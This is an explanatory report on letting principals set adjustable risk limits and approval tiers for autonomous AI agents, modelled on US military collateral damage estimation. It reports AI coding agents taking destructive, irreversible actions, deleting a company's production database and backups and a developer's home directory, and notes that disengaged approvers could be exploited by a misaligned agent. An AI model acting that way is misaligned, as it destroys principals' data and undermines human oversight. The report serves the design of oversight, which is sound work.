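# Letting people set risk limits for autonomous AI agents

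## How an adjustable risk limit for an AI agent works

A risk limit sets how much harm an AI agent may risk without asking anyone. The people the agent works for can raise or lower it. When a proposed action looks more harmful than the limit allows, someone with more authority must decide whether to go ahead. The US military does something similar when it predicts civilian harm from a strike, a procedure called collateral damage estimation. The more harm it predicts, the more senior the officer who must approve the strike.

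In this report, an agent is an AI system that takes actions toward a goal with little supervision. Unlike a chatbot that only returns text, an agent can also run commands on a computer, send messages, spend money or change records, often taking many such steps before anyone looks at the result. Researchers have no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the wording of two leading companies. OpenAI stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently on a person's behalf, while Anthropic stresses that a language model directs its own process and tool use. Either definition works here, because under both the software takes actions, some of which do damage.

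An agent's principal is the person or organization it acts for and takes instructions from. An agent can have several principals. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists Claude's principals as itself, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users of those products. They may disagree about how much risk is acceptable, which is one reason it matters who has the authority to change the limit.

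### Harm, expected harm and the limit

Harm means damage to people, property, data or anything else of value, whether it falls on the principal or on outsiders. Any forecast of harm has two parts: its probability, or how likely the damage is, and its severity, or how bad the damage would be. The European Union's AI Act, in *Article 3*, on the European Commission's site, defines risk as the combination of the two. The US standards agency NIST uses nearly the same definition in *Framing Risk* (2023). Neither prescribes a way to combine them. The simplest is to multiply:

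expected harm = probability of the harm × loss if it happens

A 2% chance of losing $20,000 has an expected harm of $400, so a company that took many such risks would lose an average of about $400 on each. A 0.04% chance of losing a million dollars also has an expected harm of $400, though a principal may reasonably feel differently about the two. Multiplying probability by loss ignores that difference, but it is enough to show how an adjustable risk limit works.

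A risk limit can also be a severity score instead of an amount of money. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a 0–10 severity scale that the company used to grade past sessions of its coding agent. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database (the live one that customers depend on) scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. A principal could set a limit of 3 on a similar scale, for instance, though a severity score doesn't account for how likely the damage is.

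A proposed action's harm estimate is the figure or grade assigned to it, in whatever unit, and the estimator is whatever produces that estimate. The risk limit is the largest estimated harm that the agent may risk without asking. It sets a level for what NIST calls risk tolerance, an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. NIST recommends no particular level. It says tolerance depends heavily on context and is likely to change over time, which is the reason to make the limit adjustable. The same company may accept far more risk on a test server than on its payroll system.

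Approval tiers cover actions above the limit. Each tier is a band of estimated harm paired with the person or body who may approve actions in it. Passing a decision to a higher tier is called escalation.

### One task through the loop

Suppose a company's server is nearly full and an engineer asks an agent to free up space. The agent finds temporary files left by other programs, old backups, and a large shared database that nobody seems to have opened for months. The company has set the risk limit at $500. The engineer may approve actions with an expected harm of up to $10,000, and the head of engineering decides on anything above that.

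The agent first proposes an action, and it must be unable to act until that action has been checked. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, for example, works inside a sandbox, a fenced-off part of the computer. *Auto-review*, a page in OpenAI's documentation, explains that the agent has to request approval before it does anything outside the sandbox, such as editing a file elsewhere or reaching a blocked network address.

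Next, the estimator grades the proposal. The estimator could be the agent itself, a separate model, a formula or a person. Suppose it estimates a 1% chance that the temporary files contain something still in use, at a cost of $200 in repeated work, for an expected harm of $2. It estimates a 2% chance that someone will need one of the old backups, at a cost of $20,000, for an expected harm of $400. It estimates a 30% chance that another team still relies on the database, at a loss of $500,000, for an expected harm of $150,000.

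The agent applies the limit mechanically. It may proceed alone only if the expected harm is no more than $500, so it can delete the temporary files and the backups but not the database.

Before sending that proposal up, the agent can look for a safer version. It could copy the database to cheap storage, check the copy, take the original offline, and delete it only after a month without complaints. There is still a 30% chance that another team loses a day's work, worth $5,000, and perhaps a 0.1% chance that the copy fails and the data are permanently lost. The expected harm is now $1,500 plus $500, or $2,000, which the engineer can approve on her own. Such revisions are welcome as long as they reduce the harm itself and not just the estimate.

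The engineer then approves or refuses. The agent should refuse some actions without asking her because they violate a hard limit, which bans a kind of action regardless of the estimated harm. For instance, the company might forbid its agents to delete the only copy of customer data. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a setting of this type. The user picks a mode that determines how often the agent asks for permission, but a "deny" rule blocks the action in every mode, including the one that skips permission prompts.

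Finally, the system records the proposal, the estimate, the decision and the outcome. The principal can then check whether the losses matched the estimates and whether the limit stopped the right actions. Codex saves transcripts of its review sessions in a folder on the user's computer by default, and OpenAI suggests that users ask Codex to analyse these transcripts before they change the policy or the permissions.

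Now suppose that the company has a bad month and lowers the limit from $500 to $100.

| Proposed action | Possible losses | Expected harm | Who decides at a $500 limit | Who decides at a $100 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete temporary files | 1% chance of $200 | $2 | The agent | The agent |
| Delete old backups | 2% chance of $20,000 | $400 | The agent | The engineer |
| Copy the database, take it offline, delete it after a month | 30% chance of $5,000 and 0.1% chance of $500,000 | $2,000 | The engineer | The engineer |
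| Delete the database at once | 30% chance of $500,000 | $150,000 | The head of engineering | The head of engineering |

Only the decision about the backups passes from the agent to a person. The estimates stay the same, and nobody has retrained the agent or rewritten its instructions. The agent also has a new reason to look for a less risky plan. If keeping one backup from each month cut the chance of regret to 0.4%, the expected harm would be $80 and the agent could go ahead on its own.

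Rules in actual use are often cruder. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has an agent escalate if its chance of success is below a threshold, the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or the cost exceeds an autonomous spending limit. The guide counts deleting files as irreversible, so an agent under this rule would stop to ask about the temporary files whatever its spending limit. The rule has the advantage of needing no estimate of how bad a deletion would be, but as a result it treats junk files and a customer database alike.

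### Asking about everything, or about nothing

The two extreme settings give simpler arrangements. With a limit of zero, the agent asks about every action that carries any estimated harm, which in practice is nearly every action, and with no limit it never asks.

Constantly asking the user for approval takes time. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count from OpenAI's own use of Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. At one minute each, the reviews would take twelve hours, most of it spent on what the researchers describe as mundane network calls and simple scripts. In the storage example, five minutes of the engineer's time cost more than the $2 that her check on the temporary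 files could save.

Constant asking also wears out the people who answer. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and took this as a sign that many click through by reflex. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks bypassed. Trębacz and colleagues saw similar behaviour at OpenAI, where some users switched to full access and others wrote exceptions so broad that they covered every command beginning with "python". A principal who first chooses to be asked about everything may loosen the settings within a few weeks until the agent rarely asks.

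An agent that never asks for approval takes up none of the user's attention and usually does no harm, but on rare occasions it does a lot. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company, and its backups. According to the company's founder, whose account appears in Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*, the agent did this with a single call to the cloud provider. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, attributes the deletion to a misread routine task and reports a 30-hour outage. Nobody could have stepped in within nine seconds, so a check had to come before the action. A risk limit would have supplied one, provided that the estimator identified what the call would delete.

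A limit between the two ends is meant to require human attention only where the stakes justify it. OpenAI's count gives an idea of how much less attention people could need to give. A separate reviewer agent judged the 720 requests in the user's place and approved 713 of them. Of the seven it denied, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. The reviewer follows a written policy and has no numerical limit, so this setup is similar to the one described here but not the same, with a model as the first approval tier. Companies and users can rewrite the policy, which serves the same purpose as moving the limit.

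### Where the arrangement sits on a scale of autonomy

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build the software around language models, describes autonomy as a setting of that software, adjustable for each task, tool and organisation. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) develops the same idea into a scale. It defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It treats autonomy as a choice separate from capability, so a very capable agent can have little autonomy if it must consult its user before each step. The scale's five levels are named after the user's role.

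1. Operator: the user plans and directs the work, and the agent acts only when the user invokes it or approves its suggestion.
2. Collaborator: both plan and carry out parts of the task, and the user can take over at any point.
3. Consultant: the agent plans and does most of the work, but asks the user for expertise and preferences along the way.
4. Approver: the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or wants a signature for a consequential action.
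5. Observer: the user can read the logs and press an emergency off switch, and has no other means of control.

An agent with a risk limit is at level 4 on Feng and colleagues' five-level scale of autonomy, where a level-1 agent asks about every action and a level-5 agent asks about none. They list "customizable conditions for seeking approval" among the controls that a level-4 agent must have. In their example, the user tells the agent in advance to ask whenever a login screen appears. A risk limit sets an amount of risk instead of naming an event, so it can also cover events that nobody thought to name. Lowering the limit makes the agent ask for permission more often, but doesn't turn it into a level-3 agent, which would consult the user about the plan.

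The fit is imperfect because Feng and colleagues recommend level 4 for work with many low-stakes decisions, while people want risk limits mainly for work in which most decisions are low-stakes but a few are not. In such work, the agent has to tell the two kinds apart.

### Two assumptions

So the scheme assumes, first, that the estimated harm is close to the actual harm. In August 2026 the developer Sebastien Guillemot asked Anthropic's model Claude Fable for a tool to manage temporary files, the mildest job in the storage example. *Bad news* (Guillemot, 2026) recounts that a safety classifier twice moved the work to a different model, ending with Claude Opus 4.8. That model detected that a link inside the temporary folder might lead a delete command to files stored elsewhere. It wrote a "safe" delete script that was supposed to work only within the folder, then tested the restriction by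 telling the script to delete Guillemot's home directory. The restriction failed, and Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* put the loss at 700 GB, including a week's work, though Guillemot could piece many files together from copies and fragments. An estimate that assumed the script worked would have rated the test nearly harmless, so the agent could have run it under a limit of either $100 or $500.

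The second assumption is that the approver makes a real decision, which requires the engineer to understand what she is approving, have time to think about it, and be free to say no. Feng and colleagues leave both assumptions as open questions for level 4. They doubt that an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential, and they warn that disengaged users may rubber-stamp requests, which a misaligned agent could exploit to win approval for riskier ones. Guarding against the first problem also worsens the second. A principal who distrusts the estimates will want to lower the limit, but each reduction sends the engineer more requests, most of them harmless, and leaves her less time for each.

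## How collateral damage estimation ties approval to expected harm

The US military uses collateral damage estimation (CDE) to predict a strike's unintended harm to people or property that would not be lawful targets. The Pentagon has released a Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction that describes the procedure in detail, *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (CJCSI 3160.01B, 2015).

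Newer versions have replaced the 2015 text. Defense Daily, a trade publication, describes the next one, 3160.01C, as classified. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) cites a version dated July 31, 2024, and still lists the same five levels of analysis, so the 2015 text is probably still a good guide to the procedure. The large exception is the casualty cut-off value, the number that linked the estimate to the approver, which the Pentagon dropped in 2018.

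### Five questions and five levels

The method is built around five questions, which somebody has to answer before any strike:

1. Has anyone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected buildings or environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Would a different weapon, or a different way of using it, spare them and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties is the attack likely to cause?
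5. Would the harm be excessive compared with the military advantage, and does a higher commander have to decide?

The last question is partly about law and partly about authority. The law of war forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage. No figure in the method settles whether a given strike meets that test, so a commander has to judge. The figures do help determine which commander that should be.

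To estimate collateral damage, an analyst works through up to five levels of analysis. At each of the first four, the analyst looks up a distance in a table and marks it around the target on a recent image. If no civilian buildings, people or other protected objects are within that distance, the result is "low" and the analysis can stop. Otherwise the result is "high", and the analyst moves to a finer level, which assumes a narrower choice of weapons and stricter conditions on their use.

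| Level | What the analysis assumes | Threshold | What a low result permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory | Under 10% probability of a serious wound | Any of those weapons |
| 2 | Any precision-guided weapon | The same | Precision-guided weapons only |
| 3 | A particular weapon | The same | That weapon, or one with a smaller hazard distance |
| 4 | A particular weapon, used in a way that limits flying fragments, with civilians indoors | Under 1% structural damage | That weapon, used in that way |
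| 5 | The weapon and conditions from the earlier levels | Estimated casualties no higher than the cut-off value | The strike as analyzed, sometimes only by day or only by night |

The 10% threshold applies to an unprotected person standing in the open in a summer uniform. A serious wound is one that needs treatment at a medical facility. The threshold limits the risk to each person but does not cap the total. If twenty people stood just outside the line, each with almost a 10% chance of a serious wound, the expected number of serious wounds would be almost two, and the result would still count as low.

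The true risk at the line should usually be smaller, because the tables include a margin for error. A weapon may miss its aimpoint, and the target may not be exactly where the coordinates put it. Suppose 90% of weapons land within 3 meters of the aimpoint and 90% of target location errors are under 4 meters. The method takes the square root of 3² + 4² and allows for a total error of 5 meters. The tables' makers combine this error with the reach of the weapon's effects and round the result up.

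At level 4, the concern shifts from fragments to collapsing buildings because most civilians nearby are assumed to be indoors. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the threshold in one passage as less than 1% structural damage to nearby buildings, and in others as a less than 1% probability that the blast causes such damage. Because one limits the amount of damage and the other the chance of any, a strike could meet one threshold but not the other.

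Level 5 replaces the distance test with a count of casualties. Strikes reach it when the first four levels cannot produce a low result. Certain targets go there whatever the distances, including buildings that serve both soldiers and civilians and places where the enemy is holding people as human shields. For each building or outdoor area that the weapon would affect, the analyst computes:

casualty estimate = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

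The casualty factor is the fraction of those people likely to be killed or injured. It is 1.0 for people in the open or close to the explosion and 0.25 for people indoors and farther away. The population density comes from a table for the region, with separate figures for day, night and special occasions such as religious holidays.

Suppose a three-story apartment building near a target measures 100 by 60 feet, for a total floor area of 18,000 square feet, and the weapon would affect a quarter of it, or 4,500 square feet. If the table gives two residents per 1,000 square feet by day and five by night, and the casualty factor is 0.25, the estimate is 4.5 × 2 × 0.25 = 2.25 casualties by day and 4.5 × 5 × 0.25 = 5.625 by night. The analyst adds the figures for all affected places and rounds up to the next whole number. If this building is the only place affected, the total is 3 by day and 6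 by night.

This estimate is close to expected harm as defined earlier, except that it assumes the weapon works as designed and leaves out passers-by whose presence nobody can predict. The instruction warns analysts never to present it as a precise casualty count.

### Levels of analysis and levels of command

A level of analysis indicates how closely an analyst has examined a strike, but doesn't by itself determine who may approve it. Approval authority depended on the noncombatant and civilian casualty cut-off value (NCV). If the casualty estimate was above the NCV, the result was "5 High", and the strike needed approval from the secretary of defense or the president unless they had delegated that authority. If it was equal to or below the NCV, the result was "5 Low", and a lower commander could approve the strike.

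The apartment building shows how much depended on the cut-off value, even with the same weapon and analysis. With a value of 10, the strike is 5 Low at any hour. With a value of 5, it is still 5 Low, but the analyst adds the restriction "Day attack only" because the night estimate of 6 exceeds the limit. With a value of zero, both the day and night estimates exceed the limit, and the decision goes to Washington.

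Even a strike with a low casualty estimate could count as "sensitive" and need approval from the top of the chain of command if its effects might cross a border or release toxic chemicals. Conversely, the commander on the spot could approve a strike that had reached the most demanding level of analysis, with several expected casualties, if the casualty cut-off value was high enough.

The cut-off value was a risk limit set by people other than the analysts. The secretary of defense or the president could issue it for each operation through the rules of engagement, which Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) describes as directives on when, where, how and against whom the military may use force. If they gave no guidance, the combatant commander, the officer in charge of operations in a region, could set the value.

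### The cut-off value from 2001 to 2018

According to retired Air Force colonel Peter Gersten, the idea came out of a missed chance to strike the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. On October 7, 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, an armed drone found Omar getting into his car in Kandahar. A lawyer at US Central Command in Florida refused to clear the strike because nobody could prove that the four people around him weren't civilians, and Omar drove away. Gersten, who led the drone operations cell at the time, told Defense Daily that Central Command held a conference several months later to agree on numbers in advance, so that a commander could tell the lawyers, "NCV value of 6. There's 4. I'm in."

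By Gersten's account, the number originally served to authorize strikes as much as to limit them. Before drones, a commander or even a pilot judged proportionality alone and quickly. Drone video let lawyers and others far away watch and object. With a number fixed beforehand, everyone knew how much harm the president and senior commanders would tolerate, which settled arguments over whether a strike could go ahead.

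Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the Pentagon, said that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, planners could accept up to 29 deaths in a strike on Saddam Hussein but needed approval from Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld or President George W. Bush at 30. Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought it was worth killing up* quotes him from an interview. A Human Rights Watch account, reprinted in *Conduct of the air war*, a page in the Red Cross (ICRC) casebook on the law of war, gives the threshold as more than 30. The one-person difference matters little, but it shows how loosely people have reported these values.

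Later limits varied by war and by target. In April 2016 Military Times, citing a recently retired senior officer, reported that the limit had been as high as 26 for some targets in Iraq during the troop surge that began in 2007, and that it was 9 in Afghanistan during the 2010 surge. The officer said the limit depended on the target's strategic value and on how sensitive local people were to foreign troops. In the US bombing campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS), which began in 2014, the limit was zero for most targets. Gersten, by then a deputy commander in that campaign, gives the limit as zero for a low-level ISIS commander and 30 for Osama bin Laden.

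The Pentagon then loosened the ISIS rules, though sources differ on when. Defense Daily dates the change to the end of 2016, but the officials who spoke to Military Times more than half a year earlier said it had been under way since the fall of 2015. They said civilian casualties had been permissible in only a few cases, but up to 10 were now permissible in several areas. A permission might cover as little as one city block and expire within hours. Both accounts could be right if these exceptions came first and a general relaxation followed, but neither source confirms that.

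Starting in the fall of 2015, the Pentagon also let Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland, who commanded the war against ISIS, approve more of the strikes with a higher risk of killing civilians. These strikes had previously needed approval from Central Command, and targets could disappear while officers waited for an answer. The riskiest missions still went to the White House.

Raising the limit and delegating authority are separate decisions, even though they happened together here. A higher cut-off value lets a strike go ahead without a request to a more senior commander. With delegation, a request is still required, but it goes to someone closer to the fighting, who can answer sooner and may share the requester's priorities. The principal of an AI agent can likewise raise the agent's limit from $500 to $1,000, or let the engineer approve what used to need approval from the head of engineering.

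The coalition dropped 1,982 bombs in March 2016, 18% more than in March 2015, but it is hard to tell how much the looser rules contributed. The Pentagon had also adopted a more aggressive strategy, with more raids and a push to recapture the Iraqi city of Ramadi.

### Why the Pentagon dropped it

In 2018 the Pentagon stopped using cut-off values and removed them from its doctrine. A spokesman, Mike Howard, told Defense Daily that "we did not find them to be either effective or useful", and the Pentagon called the removal a lesson of the campaign against ISIS. It published no supporting analysis, so the best evidence is what people who worked with the values or monitored their results have said for and against them.

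Gersten objects to any fixed number. He sees it as an attempt to quantify a moral judgment that depends on split-second circumstances, one that commanders spend their careers learning to make and whose consequences they learn to live with. When an important strike exceeded the limit, he had to request a higher one, which he says his superiors always granted, so the decision still depended on judging proportionality.

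David Deptula, a retired lieutenant general who helped plan the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, argues more narrowly that a cut-off of zero goes far beyond what international law requires and backfires, because it prolongs the war and gives a group like ISIS more time to commit atrocities. Even if he is right, there could still be a case for a limit of 5 or 10. His argument does show that a strict limit can cause harm that an estimate confined to the strike will not include.

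Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights from 2016 to 2018, wanted to keep the number or something like it. She calls it a "forcing mechanism" because officials must discuss what civilian harm they will accept before a campaign in order to choose a value. They can still have that discussion without a number, but it is easier to avoid.

Chris Woods, director of Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, says that commanders who fight from the air are disconnected from the people below and need something to make them think about the consequences. He also says there is strong evidence that a lower cut-off leads to fewer civilian casualties. He doesn't cite that evidence in the article, and the figures would need careful handling because commanders tend to get higher cut-offs where fighting is already heaviest.

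Part of the dispute is about how good the estimates are. Garlasco, who now advises the Dutch civilian-protection group PAX, doubts that the Pentagon has ever properly compared predicted deaths with actual ones, and concludes that the cut-off value served little purpose. Woods has similar doubts but sees them as a reason to keep the limit. He says he might be more relaxed about losing it if the military had well-calibrated estimates and learned from its mistakes. Garlasco is right that a limit fails in its main purpose if the estimates are worthless, since it will stop the wrong strikes. Holewinski's argument still holds in that case, because officials have to choose the number, and discuss it, before anyone makes an estimate.

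### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon still trains analysts in CDE, but it has dismantled much of the related work. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), a ProPublica investigation, describes a program launched in 2022 that called for real-time maps of where civilians were and deeper risk analysis before attacks. The Trump administration ended the program in 2025. More than a dozen current and former national security personnel told Allam that the administration had also lowered the level of authorization required for lethal force and broadened the categories of targets.

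Defense One (2026) also found that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had left the program with only a handful of staff and almost no money, although generals had explained its value to him. Human Rights Watch reports that he also removed senior military lawyers and abolished the "civilian environment teams" that helped to limit harm during operations. The DoD Inspector General (2026) evaluated the department's progress on its civilian-harm plan. According to The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026), the evaluation found that the department had not fully implemented any of the required measures.

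In March 2026, Hegseth promised "No stupid rules of engagement" in the war with Iran. But by June, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, was warning his commanders in a memo of their duty to protect civilians (Breaking Defense, *In memo to CENTCOM commanders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians*, 2026).

The Pentagon has acknowledged that US operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, not counting the strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Officials told Allam that the canceled program would almost certainly have reduced the toll, but one year's total can't show by how much, or which of the changes mattered most.

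None of this required a new method of estimation. An analyst can follow the same steps and reach the same result while a more junior officer approves the strike and fewer specialists are available to supply information about nearby civilians. Similarly, an AI agent's principals could remove most of the protection a risk limit gives without changing the estimator.

### What carries over to AI agents

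The most useful idea for AI agents is to begin with a coarse test. The level 1 distance covers almost every conventional weapon, so a strike that passes needs no decision about which weapon to use. The test may raise false alarms, but it is safe because it shouldn't clear a strike that a finer test would flag.

An agent's estimator could start with the largest loss an action could cause. Expected harm is probability times loss, so it can't exceed that largest loss. If deleting the temporary files in the storage example could cost at most $200, the action is under a $500 limit and nobody has to estimate the probability. Deleting the old backups could cost $20,000, so that action needs a closer estimate. OpenAI's sandbox for its coding agent already works somewhat like this, since actions that stay inside the sandbox go ahead without review.

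Even the coarse test requires a list of everything within reach. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call level 1 the most complex step because the analyst has to identify the nearby buildings and hazards on which all the later levels depend. An agent has to make an equivalent list, and what a delete command can affect may be harder to identify than what stands next to a target.

In CDE, the analyst also looks for a safer weapon or a better time of day before the strike goes to a higher commander. A low result holds only for the plan as analyzed, and an approval for an agent could carry the same condition. If the engineer agrees to let the agent copy the database, take it offline and delete it a month later, the agent would have to ask again before skipping the copy. Estimates also become less reliable with age, so analysts who can't obtain an image less than 90 days old must tell the commander about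 the added risk. An agent's information about which files are in use may be out of date within minutes.

When information is missing, CDE makes the more cautious assumption. Analysts count people as protected if it's unclear whether they are voluntary human shields, and they treat everyone in a building with both military and civilian uses as a civilian unless intelligence indicates otherwise. An estimator for an agent could likewise assume that a database with no known owner is in use. CDE also rounds fractional estimates up, which works badly with a very strict limit. An estimate of 0.1 casualties becomes 1, so with a cut-off value of zero, any recognized risk requires approval at the highest level. A government may want that for airstrikes, but an agent that takes thousands of small actions a day would again have to ask about nearly everything.

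The military also tests the analysts who make the estimates. The Joint Targeting School gives them a 40-hour course with two exams, and a student who scores under 80% on either has to repeat the course. NATO, Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands teach the same material at their own schools. Under the 2015 rules, graduates had to make accurate estimates under supervision before they could work alone, and to recertify after twelve months without practice. A company could set a similar exam for the model that estimates harm, and repeat it whenever the model changes. However, the military's exams mainly test whether analysts apply the method correctly, not whether the method predicts casualties well.

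### What does not carry over

AI agents have nothing like the tables behind CDE. The military uses weapons tests, combat observations and physics models to set a hazard distance for each conventional weapon, and specialists update the tables every year. A bomb of a given type has much the same reach wherever it lands, with some variation for terrain, but a delete command has no typical reach because its effect depends on its target. It can remove a scratch file or a company's only customer records, and no test of the command can measure that difference in advance.

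Most agents also don't work under a chain of command. A commander whose strike exceeds the limit knows which superior to ask for approval, in a chain that runs up to the president. An agent may have several principals, none of whom simply outranks the others. In a small firm, the person who approves a risky action may be the one who asked for it. The people the action would harm may have no role in approving it. Civilians near a target have no such role either, but the law of war requires the commander to consider them.

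The greatest difference is the range of actions. CDE covers only the use of conventional explosive weapons and the damage they do to people and structures. Even within the military, analysts don't need it for tank cannon or machine guns, and it doesn't apply to nuclear weapons or live-fire training. An agent with access to email, a bank account and a code repository can cause a leak, a bad payment or an outage within the same hour, and these harms have no common unit comparable to the casualty unless somebody invents one. The 2015 instruction also excludes "information-related capabilities", the military tools closest to what a software agent does, and leaves them to separate guidance until a future version of the method can cover them.

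## Ways to write a risk limit as a number

Before setting a risk limit, a principal has to decide what the number measures. She could convert leaks, bad payments and outages into dollars, though Nagaraj and Lee (2026) warn in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that a fixed exchange rate "hides a value judgement inside a constant". She could instead give each kind of harm its own limit.

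Even when all losses are in dollars, the choice of risk measure matters. Suppose an agent could take any of three actions. Action A has a 10% chance of losing $1,000, B has a 0.1% chance of losing $1,000,000, and C is certain to lose $300.

| Limit | A | B | C | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm, at most 5% | 10% | 0.1% | 100% | B |
| Expected loss, at most $200 | $100 | $1,000 | $300 | A |
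| Worst case, at most $10,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $300 | A and C |
| Average loss in the worst 5% of cases, at most $500 | $1,000 | $20,000 | $300 | C |

Each of these limits allows a different set of actions, and none is obviously unreasonable. The limit that suits a principal depends partly on her risk attitude, meaning how much weight she gives to bad outcomes compared with good ones.

### Five forms of limit

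A cap on the probability of harm has the form

Pr(harm) ≤ ε

where ε is the largest probability the principal accepts. For agents that manage computer networks, *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) caps the probability of a change that breaks the network's rules, and treats ε as a setting to calibrate for each deployment, not a figure for the language model to supply. Safety regulators use similar caps. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite a US aviation rule that a failure which prevents safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. In Britain, a nuclear plant is unacceptable if it exposes a member of the public to a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per year. Both rules name a unit of exposure, because a probability means little without one. For an agent the unit could be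 an action, a task or a month.

A probability cap ignores the size of the harm. The 5% cap blocks C, which costs $300, but allows B, which could cost $1 million. The regulators avoid this problem by setting the cap for a specific severity of harm, such as a lost aircraft or a death. A principal can do the same by capping the probability of a loss above some size. For example, the limit Pr(loss ≥ $100,000) ≤ 0.05% blocks B and allows A and C.

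A looser cap gives an agent more freedom on some tasks than on others. In *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026), a group of language models answers a question only when the estimated risk of error is within a cap, and otherwise defers. Doubling the cap raised the share of questions answered on the MMLU-Pro test from 33% to 66%, and the share answered wrongly from 0.7% to 3.2%. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, the same doubling raised the share answered from 7% to 75% and the share answered wrongly from 0.6% to 12.8%.

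A limit can cap expected loss, E[L] ≤ κ, as in the storage example, where κ was $500. This works well for a company that takes thousands of similar risks and can absorb an occasional large loss. But the cap doesn't show whether a single loss could bankrupt the company. If B's probability were 0.01%, its expected loss would be $100, the same as A's, and the $200 cap would allow it. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) object to averages in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* because most of an agent's steps cause almost no loss, so the average can stay low even when a few rare outcomes are disastrous.

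Expected loss is also easy to miscalculate. Nagaraj and Lee break it into the probability of a harmful action, its severity and its reach. In their simulation of a customer-service agent, multiplying the averages of the three gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true figure was $1,775. Multiplying the averages gave too low a figure because an attack on the agent raised all three factors at once.

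A cap on the worst-case loss, max L ≤ M, is useful as a coarse first test because it needs no probabilities. But it treats a one-in-ten chance of disaster the same as a one-in-a-billion chance, and almost any action could lead to disaster somehow. Someone therefore has to decide which outcomes are too unlikely to count, which amounts to setting a probability threshold.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also called expected shortfall, is a compromise between the average and the worst case. It is the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. The definition uses value at risk, VaR_u, which is the smallest loss that at least a fraction u of cases do not exceed:

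CVaR_τ = 1/(1 − τ) × ∫ VaR_u du, with u running from τ to 1

Setting τ to 95% means averaging the losses over the worst 5% of cases. A loses $1,000 in all of those cases. B loses $1 million in one in fifty of them and nothing in the rest, so its average loss is $20,000.

Value at risk alone would be a poor limit. B's value at risk is zero at the 95% level, because 99.9% of cases lose nothing. Nagaraj and Lee added more and more controls to their simulated agent and compared its value at risk and CVaR with a limit of $2,500. Value at risk at the 99% level eventually fell below the limit, but CVaR never did, because a few irreversible payments, typically about $80,000, still got through.

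CVaR depends heavily on the rarest outcomes, for which there is the least evidence. If B's true probability were 0.2% instead of 0.1%, its CVaR would double to $40,000, but the two probabilities would be hard to distinguish using a record of a thousand similar actions. CVaR also depends on the choice of τ. B's CVaR is $100,000 when calculated over the worst 1% of cases instead of the worst 5%.

The last form is a grid of probability against severity. Koessler and colleagues note that both scales can use ranges instead of exact numbers, which suits an estimator that can say "unlikely" but not "0.1%". A company might fill in its grid like this:

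| | Loss under $1,000 | $1,000 to $100,000 | Over $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under 1% | Agent | Agent | Engineer |
| 1% to 20% | Agent | Engineer | Head of engineering |
| Over 20% | Agent | Head of engineering | Head of engineering |

Under this grid, the agent may take C on its own but must ask the engineer about A and B. The company can set the rule for each box separately, so it can tolerate small, certain losses and still be strict about unlikely disasters. But the grid ignores differences within a box and gives odd results near the boundaries. A 1% chance of losing $1,000 goes to the engineer, though its expected loss is $10, while the agent may accept a 0.9% chance of losing $90,000, with an expected loss of $810. An action with several possible outcomes may also fall into more than one box. The plan to archive the shared database had a 30% chance of a $5,000 loss and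 a 0.1% chance of a $500,000 loss. If the stricter box applies, the plan goes to the head of engineering, although its expected loss was only $2,000.

### Training an agent to work under a cap

So far the limit has been a test that something outside the agent applies to each proposal. Developers can also train an agent to plan with a cap in mind. The usual framework is a constrained Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings and chooses an action, which brings a reward for progress on the task and a cost for harm. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem as

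maximize E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ κ

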